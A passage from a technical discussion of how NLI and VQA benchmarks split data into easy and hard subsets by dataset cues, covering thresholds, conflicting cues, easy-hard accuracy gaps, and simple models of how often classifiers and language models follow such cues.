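Dancette and colleagues wanted rules that together predict answers well, so they compared combinations of minimum support and minimum confidence by the accuracy of a classifier built from the resulting rules. To build the classifier, they took the most confident correct rule for each training example, which left 115,718 different rules. The classifier answers a new example by a vote among the matching rules, weighted by their confidence.

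With the chosen minimums of 30% for confidence and about 8 for support, the classifier was right 42.3% of the time, nearly as often as a neural network given only the question (44.1%). A low threshold makes sense for this purpose because a weak rule is better than none when no stronger one applies.

It also gives very wide coverage, as the 1.12 million rules match all but 3,375 of the 214,354 validation examples. The hard subset is almost 200 times as large as HypoNLI's for SNLI, so its sampling error is small. UpDown, a 2018 model, scored 33.9% on it, with an interval of roughly ±0.4 points.

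The disadvantage is that "easy" means much less, because a single correct rule makes an example easy even if that rule is usually wrong. The classifier built from the rules gets only 61.1% of the easy examples right. In the other 39%, either the votes for a wrong answer outweighed those for the right one, or the classifier did not include the correct rule.

Raising the threshold would also have a less predictable effect than in HypoNLI. An example's only correct rule might have a confidence of 35%. Raising the minimum confidence to 40% would remove that rule. The example would then become a counterexample if any other rule still matched it, so the hard subset could grow.

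A rule with 100% confidence may rest on only about 8 examples. Dancette and colleagues report that confidence is slightly lower overall on the validation set, though most rules stay above 30%. Individual rules can change much more. For example, the words "holding", "this" and "what" together with a racket predict the answer "tennis racket" with 75.0% confidence in the training set, based on 26 examples, but with 33.3% confidence in the validation set, based on three.

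### Reporting several thresholds

Because λ changes the strength of the cues, the size of the subsets and the number of chance patterns, a gap at one threshold may not hold at another. Evaluators should therefore report the gap at several thresholds, with the number of instances and a confidence interval for each. For HypoNLI, Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 0.8 when pruning the training data but always tested on the same easy and hard subsets, so they did not report the gap at several thresholds.

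The closest example in NLI is by Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*. Theirs is the selection method mentioned earlier, which uses a simple classifier of words from both sentences. They scored each instance by the highest probability the classifier gave to any wrong label. Their λ is the minimum for this score, so it measures how badly the words mislead the classifier and is not a pattern-label probability. These are some of their accuracies on SNLI's development set:

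| | All instances | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (2017) | 88.2% | 62.8% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| ESIM using parse trees | 88.1% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| ESIM without word order | 82.4% | 48.6% | 44.2% | 40.5% |
| Human annotators | 88.3% | 81.9% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| Most common label | 33.8% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 43.3% |

All three models get steadily worse as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while human accuracy falls by only about a point. If the higher threshold had just selected more ambiguous sentences, human accuracy should have fallen more. Each threshold needs its own baseline because the mix of labels changes with the subset, as the last row shows. At λ = 0.7, the version of ESIM without word order does worse than always guessing the most common label.

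ESIM with parse trees beats ordinary ESIM at all three thresholds, though it is no better on the full set. But the three results are not independent, because the subsets are nested and every instance at λ = 0.7 is also in the other two. Non-overlapping bands, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, would give separate estimates. The lead at 0.7 is only about 22 instances out of 999. Nie and colleagues chose 0.7 as their main threshold because higher values leave too little data. At 0.95, only 148 instances remain, and a score near 55% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points.

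*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy over a range of cut-offs. It uses GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about photographs, and selects questions whose answer is rare for that kind of question, such as "blue" for the colour of a rose. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most α times as often as the average answer in its group, so a lower α leaves only rarer answers.

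To check that this measure detects bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained one model on balanced data and another of the same design on unbalanced data. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%. On rare answers, the balanced model led by 3.5 points at the loosest of three cut-offs, 4.3 at the middle one and 6.3 at the strictest. This lead grew as the answers became rarer, which a single cut-off would not have shown. The researchers then tested a model that received the correct list of objects instead of the photograph. Its accuracy hardly changed with the cut-off α, so part of the decline in other models' accuracy may come from difficulty in recognizing unusual objects.

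A single cut-off can also hide an effect. Brown and colleagues removed the VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to guess without the video, then compared a model's scores with and without the video on the remaining questions. When they removed 19.5% of the questions, the model scored 12.4 points higher with the video, compared with 12.2 after removing the same number at random. When they removed 54%, the difference was 14.1 to 14.7 points, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 for random removal. The two trials also ranked the questions differently, so the amount removed may not be the only reason for the change. Random removal is a useful control at any threshold because it shows how reducing the size of the test set affects the score.

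Researchers who create their own cues can avoid the trade-off between strong cues and large hard subsets. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), each image has an object and an added texture, and the researchers set the probability that the texture matches the object's class in training. They test models on separate images in which the object and texture indicate different classes, so the hard subset can be as large as they want even when the cue is almost always right in training.

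## What happens when the cues in one instance disagree?

A hypothesis can contain several patterns from HypoNLI's list, and they may point to different labels. Liu and colleagues count an instance as easy if every pattern points to the gold label and hard if none does, and they leave out instances where only some do.

The rule compares each cue only with the gold label, so an instance can be hard even if its cues disagree with each other. In the hypothesis about the gentleman and the toilet seat, "no" points to contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" to neutral (82.4%), but the gold label is entailment. If the gold label were neutral, the same hypothesis would be mixed. An instance with disagreeing cues can be hard only if there are at least three labels, because with two, one of the cues always matches the gold label.

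Liu and colleagues do not report how many instances they left out for being mixed, but their other figures give a rough upper limit. Their deletions from SNLI's training data imply that at most 32.6% of the training instances contain a pattern above 0.8, and the easy and hard subsets cover 21.2% of the test set. If the test set resembles the training data, at most about 11% of the test set, or some 1,100 instances, is mixed. The true number is probably lower, because some of the deletions were made only to balance the labels, but it could still easily exceed the 327 instances in the hard subset.

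### Why unanimity favours instances with one cue

Suppose each cue in an instance is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. An instance with n cues is then easy with probability 0.8ⁿ and hard with probability 0.2ⁿ.

| Cues in the instance | Easy | Hard | Mixed, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48% |

With 1,000 instances of each kind, the hard subset would contain 200 + 40 + 8 = 248 instances, 81% of them with a single cue. The easy subset would contain 1,952 instances, 41% of them with a single cue. The subsets would therefore differ in the number of cues per instance as well as in whether the cues are right.

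The easy and hard subsets would probably differ in sentence length too, since a longer hypothesis has room for more patterns. Liu and colleagues do not report the lengths, but a hard subset made mostly of single-cue instances should contain shorter sentences. Length is related to the label in SNLI, so a difference in length could also change the mix of labels. One simple check is to compute the easy-hard gap only for instances with a single cue, which the unanimity rule does not affect. This would keep most of the hard subset.

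Real patterns are not independent, however. A hypothesis that begins "A tall human" contains both "tall human" and "A # human", which point to neutral with probabilities of 99.7% and 94.1%, so the same three words count as two cues. If two patterns always occur together, they are right or wrong together, so they behave like a single cue and never produce a mixed instance. The loss of hard instances is then smaller than in the table. In HypoNLI's SNLI subsets, 84% of the instances are easy, which is close to the 80% expected with one cue per instance and below the 94% expected with two independent cues.

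### Rules that keep mixed instances

In VQA-CE, Dancette and colleagues remove some conflicts by keeping only the most accurate of any rules with the same conditions. For example, if questions containing "is" and "there" have the answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, they keep only the rule that predicts "yes". Rules with different conditions can still disagree about an example. An example goes into the easy subset if at least one matching rule is correct, even if most of them are wrong.

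Another option is to let the strongest cue decide. This also keeps every instance with a cue, and it makes the hard subset larger. For instances with two independent cues that are each right 80% of the time, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Easy | Hard | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cues must agree with the gold label (HypoNLI) | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| One correct cue is enough (VQA-CE) | 96% | 4% | 0% |
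| The strongest cue decides | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The strongest-cue rule labels 20% of instances as hard. Both cues are wrong in only 4% of instances, and in the other 16% the weaker cue points to the gold label. A model that relied entirely on cues could get some of that 16% right by following the weaker cue, so correct answers on these additional instances are weaker evidence that a model doesn't rely on cues.

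The choice of the strongest cue may also be arbitrary. The cue "no" is stronger than "his way" by 0.3 percentage points, but a probability near 82% has a standard error of about 1.7 points if it comes from 500 training instances, and 5.4 points if it comes from 50. The choice doesn't matter in this instance because both cues are wrong. In a mixed instance, with a difference that small, chance could determine whether the instance is labelled easy or hard.

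### Weighing all the cues together

A classifier can combine the cues instead of picking one. If two cues a and b are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, the probability of label l is proportional to the product of the two separate probabilities:

p(l|a, b) ∝ p(l|a) × p(l|b)

Applying this to "no" and "his way" requires an assumption about how the rest of each pattern's probability is divided. If it is split equally between the other two labels, contradiction gets 48%, neutral 47% and entailment 5%. Entailment gets so little because both cues count against it, even though they favor different labels.

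Whether this instance counts as hard depends on how the evaluator uses the probabilities. Gururangan and colleagues counted every instance that their classifier mislabelled, and here the most probable label is wrong, so it would be hard. Nie and colleagues required a single wrong label to have a high probability, usually at least 0.7. Judged by these two patterns alone, the instance would not qualify, because the most probable wrong label reaches only 48%. HypoNLI counts it as hard without weighing anything. (The real classifiers also use the other words in the sentence, and Nie and colleagues' uses the premise as well, so their actual results may differ.)

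Weighing the cues would also change VQA-CE. Dancette and colleagues did not use their voting classifier to sort the examples. The classifier gets every hard example wrong, along with about 57,000 of the 147,681 easy ones. If they had defined hard examples as those it gets wrong, the hard subset would have grown from 63,298 to roughly 121,000 examples.

The drawback is that an instance's subset depends on the classifier's weights. A different classifier, or the same one trained on different data, may put the instance in the other subset. It is also harder to tell which cue was responsible for the assignment.

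### Reporting each combination separately

Mixed instances can also be scored separately. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) does this with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. An alley or a fire hydrant suggests a city car, and a forest road or a cow suggests a country car. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, on images in which all combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

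| Background | Object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.25% | about 99% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.25% | 28.4% |

(The accuracies follow from the drops that Li and colleagues report relative to a weighted average of 97.6%.)

Compared with the top row, a wrong background lowers the score by about 17 points and a wrong object by about 13. Two wrong cues lower it by 71 points, rather than the roughly 30 expected if the two effects added up. One correct cue seems to make up for much of the harm done by the other. HypoNLI's unanimity rule would keep only the top and bottom rows, which would show a very large gap but not how much each cue contributes to it. Li and colleagues also wanted separate scores because training a model to ignore one cue can make it rely more on another.

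A second wrong cue sometimes matters less. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked six audio models to name the emotion in recordings of speech. They added a wrong emotion label to the prompt, presented as a classifier's output, as a reference label, or as both. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the wrong label for 86% of the recordings when it was presented as the classifier's output, 68% as the reference, and 87% as both. For five of the six models, adding the reference to the classifier's label raised the rate by at most 4 points, though two of them were already at 100% with the classifier's label alone. For the sixth, Audio-Flamingo-3, it rose from 52% to 68%.

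The results may differ from those on UrbanCars because the second wrong cue in UrbanCars replaces a correct one, while in the audio experiment it is added where there was no cue before. The audio experiment is therefore closer to comparing HypoNLI's single-cue hard instances with those that have two wrong cues. It suggests that the instances with two wrong cues may not be much harder if models already follow the first cue most of the time.

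Scoring each combination of right and wrong cues separately requires enough instances of every combination. With k cues there are 2ᵏ combinations, so ten cues would give 1,024. Some combinations would also have very few instances in an ordinary test set. If 10,000 test images had the same proportions as the UrbanCars training data, only 25 would have two wrong cues. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own images.

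Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) also created their own combinations in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, which score the responses of language models. Each of about 1,300 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, and both come in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine combinations. The easy score is the average accuracy on the three combinations where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and the hard score is the average on the three where the incorrect response does. The remaining three compare responses in the same style.

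Every prompt appears in all nine cells, so the easy and hard scores cover the same questions. However, the design does not fully separate length from formatting. In the safety category, for instance, the correct responses average 172 tokens without Markdown and 385 with it. The benchmark avoids mixed cues by leaving out short responses with Markdown, so it never compares a formatted response with a longer plain one.

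Instances whose cues disagree can show which cue a model prefers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes training data in which colour, shape and size predict the label equally well, so a network could learn any of the three and do equally well on similar data. Testing the network on objects whose colour, shape and size indicate different labels shows which cue it follows. HypoNLI's mixed instances could serve the same purpose, although natural sentences also differ in many other ways.

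### Cues that nobody listed

These rules apply only to cues the evaluator has found. In SNLI, "outdoors" points to entailment with a probability of 0.788, just below HypoNLI's threshold of 0.8. Suppose a hypothesis contains "outdoors" and one listed pattern that points to neutral, and the gold label is entailment. HypoNLI counts the instance as hard, although a model could get it right by relying on "outdoors". With a threshold of 0.78, the instance would count as mixed.

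"Hard" means hard for the listed cues. If unlisted cues often point to the gold label in the hard subset, a model that relies on them will score higher there, and the easy-hard gap will understate its overall reliance on cues. If unlisted cues often point to a wrong label there, the gap will be larger than the listed cues alone would produce.

Instances outside both subsets also contain cues. Most of those without a listed cue seem to contain a weaker one, since only 4% of SNLI's training data remained after the deletions at a threshold of 0.5.

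VQA-CE has unlisted cues as well, even with more than a million rules. A neural network that saw only the questions answered 11.6% of the hard examples correctly, or about 7,300 of them, even though every matching rule gives a wrong answer on these examples. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but others may come from regularities that the rules miss, since the rules ignore word order and leave out rare combinations. Evaluators could run the same check on HypoNLI by scoring a classifier that sees only the hypotheses on the hard subset.

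We also can't assume that a model that resists the listed cues will resist others. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much 18 vision-language models relied on two different cues when asked whether an object was in a photo. For the first cue, they erased the object but left the things that usually appear with it, such as the rest of a kitchen around a missing fork. For the second, they pasted onto the photo a sentence denying that a visible object was there. They measured reliance on each cue as the model's error rate on the misleading photos minus its error rate on a control question or edit that was not misleading. The correlation between the two kinds of reliance was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. The interval is wide because there were only 18 models, but it suggests that a strong positive correlation is unlikely.

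## What should an unbiased model score on each subset?

Liu and colleagues hold that an ideally unbiased model should score about the same on the easy subset as on the hard one. They don't say how high that score should be, and a model can meet the standard without understanding anything. Compare four imaginary models in a task with three labels:

| Invented model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
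| Always follows the cue | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Never gives the cued label, guesses between the other two | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
| Guesses at random | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Always gives the correct label | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In HypoNLI, the pure cue-follower scores 100% on the easy subset and 0% on the hard subset even if some instances have several cues, because the unanimity rule ensures that the cues in each instance are all right or all wrong. The cue-avoider's score of 50% on the hard subset assumes that the cues in each instance point to only one label. In the hypothesis about the toilet seat, they point to both wrong labels, so a model that avoided both would choose the correct one.

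A model that avoids the labels that the cues suggest depends on the cues as much as a model that chooses those labels, so a large negative gap is also a sign of bias. A gap of zero shows little by itself, since random guessing also produces one. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends reporting the score on the worse subset along with the gap.

### When the premise says nothing

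A model can also show a gap without using any cue if it favours one label and that label is more common in one subset. This matters for a test by Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) in *Don't Learn, Ground*. They sampled 276 hypotheses from the easy part of Gururangan and colleagues' SNLI split and 285 from the hard part, then replaced every premise with "Something is happening." A version of RoBERTa trained for NLI still gave the original gold label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses but only 28.1% of the hard ones. Ignatev and colleagues compared these scores with the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and took the gap and the below-chance hard score as signs of substantial bias.

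However, almost any hypothesis is neutral given that premise. The reported scores for each label imply that 88 of the easy hypotheses and 70 of the hard ones were originally neutral. A model that read the new premise correctly and always answered "neutral" would therefore score about 32% on the easy sample and 25% on the hard one, a gap of 7 points. RoBERTa's 28.1% on the hard sample is not unusually low by comparison. Its 51.4% on the easy sample is stronger evidence of bias, because it is well above both references.

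### What the gap measures under a simple model

Real models fall somewhere between the imaginary ones. Suppose a model follows the cue with probability r, and otherwise works from the whole input and answers correctly with probability a. Following the cue always gives the right answer on the easy subset and a wrong one on the hard subset, so

easy accuracy = r + (1 − r)a

hard accuracy = (1 − r)a

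Subtracting the hard accuracy from the easy accuracy leaves *r*, the probability that the model follows the cue. InferSent scored 97.2% on HypoNLI's easy SNLI subset and 58.9% on the hard one, so *r* is 38.3%. Dividing the hard accuracy by 1 − *r* gives an *a* of about 95%.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a simpler measure for tasks with two labels, the error rate on instances where the cue conflicts with the feature that should decide the label. This counts every error as cue-following, including ordinary mistakes. It therefore exceeds the result of a pairwise comparison by the error rate on instances where the cue and the proper feature agree. InferSent's error rate on the hard subset is 41.1%, which is the gap of 38.3 points plus the 2.8% of easy instances it got wrong.

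The gap equals r only if a is the same on both subsets. If a differs, the formula becomes

gap = r + (1 − r)(a_easy − a_hard)

A model that never used a cue could still score 95% on the easy subset and 85% on the hard one, a gap of 10 points, if the hard instances were more difficult to understand or had more wrong gold labels.

Testing people on the same subsets gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from such differences. Mikula and colleagues did this for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, which they split by features such as the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question. Three people had answered each validation question, so the researchers could score the annotators against one another and calculate a human gap. They attributed the smallest human gap to natural difficulty, and consider it meaningful to reduce a model's gap only down to that level.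 Liu and colleagues give no human scores for HypoNLI, but the human gap may not be zero there either, since people scored about 7 points lower on Nie and colleagues' misleading SNLI instances than on the full set.

Mikula and colleagues also allow for sampling error by repeatedly resampling each subset and measuring the distance between the nearest ends of the two 95% ranges. Measuring between the nearest ends of InferSent's confidence intervals would reduce its gap from 38.3 points to about 32.

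*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) measures bias by how far a classifier's reliance on each feature differs from an optimal classifier's, rather than by whether accuracy is equal across subsets. By that standard, some use of a cue may be justified. For example, if the premise doesn't help a model distinguish neutral from contradiction, choosing contradiction when the hypothesis contains "no" will usually improve its score on SNLI, but it will also widen the gap between the easy and hard subsets.

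### Scores of models from 2016 to 2019

Liu and colleagues trained six models on each corpus and tested them on the corresponding subsets. The MultiNLI scores are for the genres that were not in the training data.

| | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | Gap | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent (2017) | 97.2% | 58.9% | 38.3 | 92.7% | 54.4% | 38.3 |
| DAM (2016) | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 92.0% | 55.1% | 36.9 |
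| ESIM (2017) | 97.7% | 68.2% | 29.5 | 93.9% | 65.6% | 28.3 |
| BERT (2018) | 98.2% | 71.2% | 27.0 | 95.2% | 75.0% | 20.2 |
| XLNet (2019) | 98.0% | 73.6% | 24.4 | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 98.9% | 75.8% | 23.1 | 96.5% | 81.4% | 15.1 |

No model was close to equally accurate on the easy and hard subsets, but the models with higher overall scores had smaller gaps. Nearly all the improvement came on the hard subsets, because even InferSent had little room to improve on the easy ones. Making a model larger did not always help. In their later study of debiasing strategies, Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on HypoNLI's hard subset for MultiNLI's new genres. The larger XLNet scored 81.7% and the smaller one 77.9%, but the larger RoBERTa scored 79.2% and the smaller one 80.9%. The subset has 371 instances, so RoBERTa's drop amounts to about six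 answers and could easily be chance.

Gururangan and colleagues had found smaller gaps on SNLI with their classifier-based split. They tested DAM, ESIM and DIIN, a model from 2018:

| | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | Gap | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 23.0 | 85.7% | 56.2% | 29.5 |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 21.3 | 85.2% | 58.9% | 26.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 20.7 | 86.8% | 64.4% | 22.4 |

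(The MultiNLI scores are again for new genres.)

On SNLI, all six of Liu and colleagues' models scored 7 to 10 points lower on HypoNLI's hard subset than on SNLI-hard. On MultiNLI, however, DAM scored about the same on both hard subsets, and ESIM scored higher on HypoNLI's (65.6% compared with 58.9%). Each team trained its own copy of ESIM, and Liu and colleagues' copy also scored 3.6 points higher on the whole test set, which may explain part of the difference.

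### Why stronger models had smaller gaps

A smaller gap between the easy and hard subsets does not necessarily mean that a model relies less on cues, because a model that makes few errors overall has little room for a large gap. On SNLI, RoBERTa's gap was much smaller than InferSent's, but its error rate was 22 times as high on the hard subset as on the easy one (24.2% and 1.1%), compared with about 15 times for InferSent (41.1% and 2.8%).

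The model with r and a also fits these scores poorly. It implies that InferSent was right 95% of the time when it ignored the cue, and RoBERTa 99%. But their overall scores imply accuracies of only about 83% and 91% on the SNLI instances in neither subset.

A more plausible model may be one that uses cues as a fallback. Suppose it works out the correct answer with probability k. If it can't, it follows the cue with probability c, and otherwise guesses at random among the three labels. Then

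easy accuracy = k + (1 − k)(c + (1 − c)/3)

hard accuracy = k + (1 − k)(1 − c)/3

The gap is (1 − k)c. As in the simpler model, this is the share of instances in which the cue determines the answer. The gap can shrink because the model works out the answer more often or because it follows cues less often when it cannot.

The two published scores are enough to calculate k and c:

| SNLI | Works out the answer (k) | Follows the cue if stuck (c) |
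|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 58% | 90% |
| DAM | 61% | 92% |
| ESIM | 67% | 90% |
| BERT | 70% | 91% |
| XLNet | 73% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 75% | 93% |

By this calculation, the stronger models solved more instances but were just as likely to follow a cue when they couldn't solve one. On MultiNLI, k similarly rises from 51% for InferSent to 80% for RoBERTa, while c stays between 74% and 78%. We would expect the lower c because MultiNLI's cues are weaker. The calculation assumes that k is the same on both subsets, so it overstates c if hard instances are more difficult for other reasons.

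### How much the cues raise the overall score

A large gap between easy and hard scores can have a small effect on the overall score if the two subsets are small. InferSent scored 84.5% on the whole SNLI test set and about 83% on the 7,737 instances in neither subset. If its easy score fell from 97.2% to about 83%, its overall score would drop by 2.6 points. If its hard score also rose to about 83%, its overall score would regain 0.8 points, for a net loss of 1.8. The net loss would be about 1 point for RoBERTa on SNLI and about 2 points for InferSent on MultiNLI.

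A harsher estimate assumes that, without help from cues, InferSent would score 58.9% on the easy subset, the same as on the hard one. Its overall score would then fall by 6.9 points. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the cues in the hard subset mislead the model rather than being absent.

Both estimates cover only the cues on HypoNLI's list, but weaker cues probably also raise InferSent's 83%. A classifier-based split captures many more of these weaker cues. In Gururangan and colleagues' test, DAM scored 84.7% overall and 69.4% on the hard subset, so lowering its easy score to match the hard one would reduce its overall score by 15.3 points.

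Gururangan and colleagues attributed most of the models' success to easy instances. This is true, but partly because the easy subset is larger. About 73% of DAM's correct answers on SNLI were on easy instances, but a model equally accurate on both subsets would get 67% of its correct answers there.

### Results for newer models

Researchers have tested newer language models on classifier-based splits, though not on HypoNLI's own subsets. In Ignatev and colleagues' samples, with the original premises, GPT-4o scored 96.3% on easy SNLI instances and 85.6% on hard ones, while RoBERTa trained for NLI scored 98.9% and 83.1%. The gaps are 10.7 and 15.8 points, each with a 95% interval of roughly ±5, so GPT-4o's smaller gap could be due to chance.

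GPT-4o's gap also varies by label, from 7 points for contradiction to 9 for entailment and 20 for neutral. The overall gap of 10.7 points slightly understates the difference between the subsets because neutral instances make up 32% of the easy sample but only 25% of the hard one. Giving each label equal weight raises the gap to 11.9 points.

The gap has become much smaller on MultiNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to split the development set for the genres in MultiNLI's training data into easy and hard instances. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model from 2025, scored 93.6% on the easy instances and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of 6.2 points. In 2018, DIIN had a gap of 23.5 points for the same genres on Gururangan and colleagues' split. The comparison is approximate because the two splits used different classifiers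 and test instances, and because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected OLMo's answers for any constant preference for one label.

OLMo can still use the cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premise, its accuracy fell less on easy instances than on hard ones, widening the gap from 6.2 to 24.3 points. This fits the fallback model because the cues mattered much more when OLMo could not work out the answer from both sentences.

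The way a model learns the task may also affect the gap. DIIN learned from about 393,000 labelled MultiNLI pairs, while OLMo received only an instruction. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) studies a different cue, the tendency of an entailed hypothesis to have a more common predicate (roughly, verb) than its premise. The language models in the study did poorly on instances that reversed this pattern, and further training on NLI data made them rely on it more.

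Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared instances with and without the usual cues. They took sentences from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and had two language models write hypotheses, either in the style of MultiNLI or with instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers then checked the labels. Without the premise, the classifier trained on MultiNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs correctly, but only 41.9% of the others. Eight other language models, given both sentences, scored 98% to 100% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 93% to 98% on the cue-free ones. Each model did better with the cues, but only by 0.8 to 5 points, and some of that difference may be due to the cue-free hypotheses being longer. The test also doesn't measure how the models handle misleading cues, because the cue-free pairs are not a hard subset.

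### Checking for bias through the labels a model predicts

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, judge bias by how often a model predicts each label rather than by comparing accuracies. They select instances that contain a cue, with equal numbers of each gold label, and expect an unbiased model to predict each label a third of the time. GPT-5.1 predicted entailment for 40.7% of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs whose two sentences scored as very similar on an automatic measure, and neutral for 44.0% of 3,000 pairs with low similarity.

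We can use these figures to estimate r in the simple model. If a model follows the cue with probability r and spreads its other answers evenly over the three labels, it predicts the cued label with probability r + (1 − r)/3. This gives GPT-5.1 an r of about 11% for high similarity and 16% for low similarity. But uneven predictions can have other causes, such as entailments that are harder to recognize when the two sentences share few words.

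Sun and colleagues also built test sets in which every instance has three or five cues that all point to entailment. Only a third of the gold labels are entailment, so a model that followed only the cues would score 33%. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% with three cues and 55.8% with five, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81.9% and 61.1%. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 rose to 87.9% with three cues but only to 57.1% with five.

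The reference score for the five-cue set depends on how the reader interprets a pronoun. In one neutral instance, the premise describes a constable named Alex and the hypothesis is about "he". Sun and colleagues label it neutral because Alex could be a woman. A reader who assumed "he" meant Alex would answer "entailment" on all such instances and score 67% overall with no other mistakes. That assumption could account for most of the errors GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 made with five cues.

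## Can a gap appear in a model that reads the whole input?

A model that reads the whole input can still show a gap, for two reasons. The hard instances may be more difficult than the easy ones, or have a different mix of labels, for reasons unrelated to the cue. The model may also do best by following the cue when the rest of the input leaves the label uncertain. A gap alone therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the premise.

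### Harder sentences and different labels

"Nobody is eating" contradicts "A man is eating a sandwich", and a reader needs to do little more than notice that one sentence denies the other. "There is no food in the fridge" follows from "The fridge is empty", but the reader has to connect emptiness with the absence of food. Both hypotheses contain a negation, so a split that treats negation as a cue for contradiction would label the first pair easy and the second hard. The second pair could still be more difficult for a model that had never associated negation with contradiction.

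Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show how much such differences can matter for another cue, word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which suggests entailment. They trained two models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the template-based challenge set, and on MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

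| | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, entailed | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| HANS, not entailed | 12.9% | 56.2% |
| Gap on HANS | 86.3 points | 43.7 points |
| MultiNLI, entailed | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| MultiNLI, not entailed | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| Gap on MultiNLI | 13.9 points | 3.5 points |

RoBERTa's gap for the same cue is 43.7 points on HANS and 3.5 on MultiNLI. The HANS pairs that are not entailed depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive or the word "probably". Joshi and colleagues point out that if the label changes while the cue stays the same, something else must change too, and the model has to understand that as well. The 3.5-point gap may understate how much the model relies on the cue, because some of the MultiNLI pairs that are not entailed probably contain a negation, a different cue that a model could use to get them right.

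The label mix is a particular problem when evaluators study one cue at a time. If the cue is "no", every easy instance is labeled contradiction and every hard instance is labeled entailment or neutral. Suppose a model never uses cues and correctly labels 95% of contradictions, 90% of entailments and 80% of neutral instances. Suppose also that the hard instances for each cue are split evenly between the other two labels.

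| Invented example: cue points to | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Entailment | 90% | 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| Neutral | 80% | 92.5% | −12.5 points |

If each kind of cue accounts for a third of both subsets, these gaps cancel out. If cues for contradiction account for 60% of each subset and cues for the other two labels account for 20% each, a gap of 4 points remains. Liu and colleagues do not report the label mix of HypoNLI's subsets, but a gap of this size could explain only a small part of the 23 to 38 points they found on SNLI. Scoring each gold label separately removes the problem. For example, GPT-4o's gap on the classifier-based SNLI split remained within all three labels.

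### When following the cue is the best choice

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and every instance has a cue, which is right in 80% of them. A model also gets the right answer from the rest of the input 75% of the time, and its reading errors are unrelated to whether the cue is right. The cue is right and the reading wrong in 20% of instances (0.8 × 0.25), while the reading is right and the cue wrong in 15% (0.2 × 0.75). The cue is therefore the better guess when the two disagree, and the most accurate predictor always follows it.

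If the reading becomes 90% reliable, only the cue is right in 8% of instances and only the reading is right in 18%, so the most accurate predictor now always follows the reading.

| Reliability of the reading | Strategy | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Follow the cue (best) | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 75% | Follow the reading | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | Follow the cue | 100% | 0% | 80% |
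| 90% | Follow the reading (best) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The best predictor's gap falls from 100 points to 0 because its reading improves. The cue is as informative as before, and the predictor still picks the more probable answer. If a developer had instead closed the gap when the model's reading was 75% reliable, by making it ignore the cue, its overall accuracy would have dropped from 80% to 75%.

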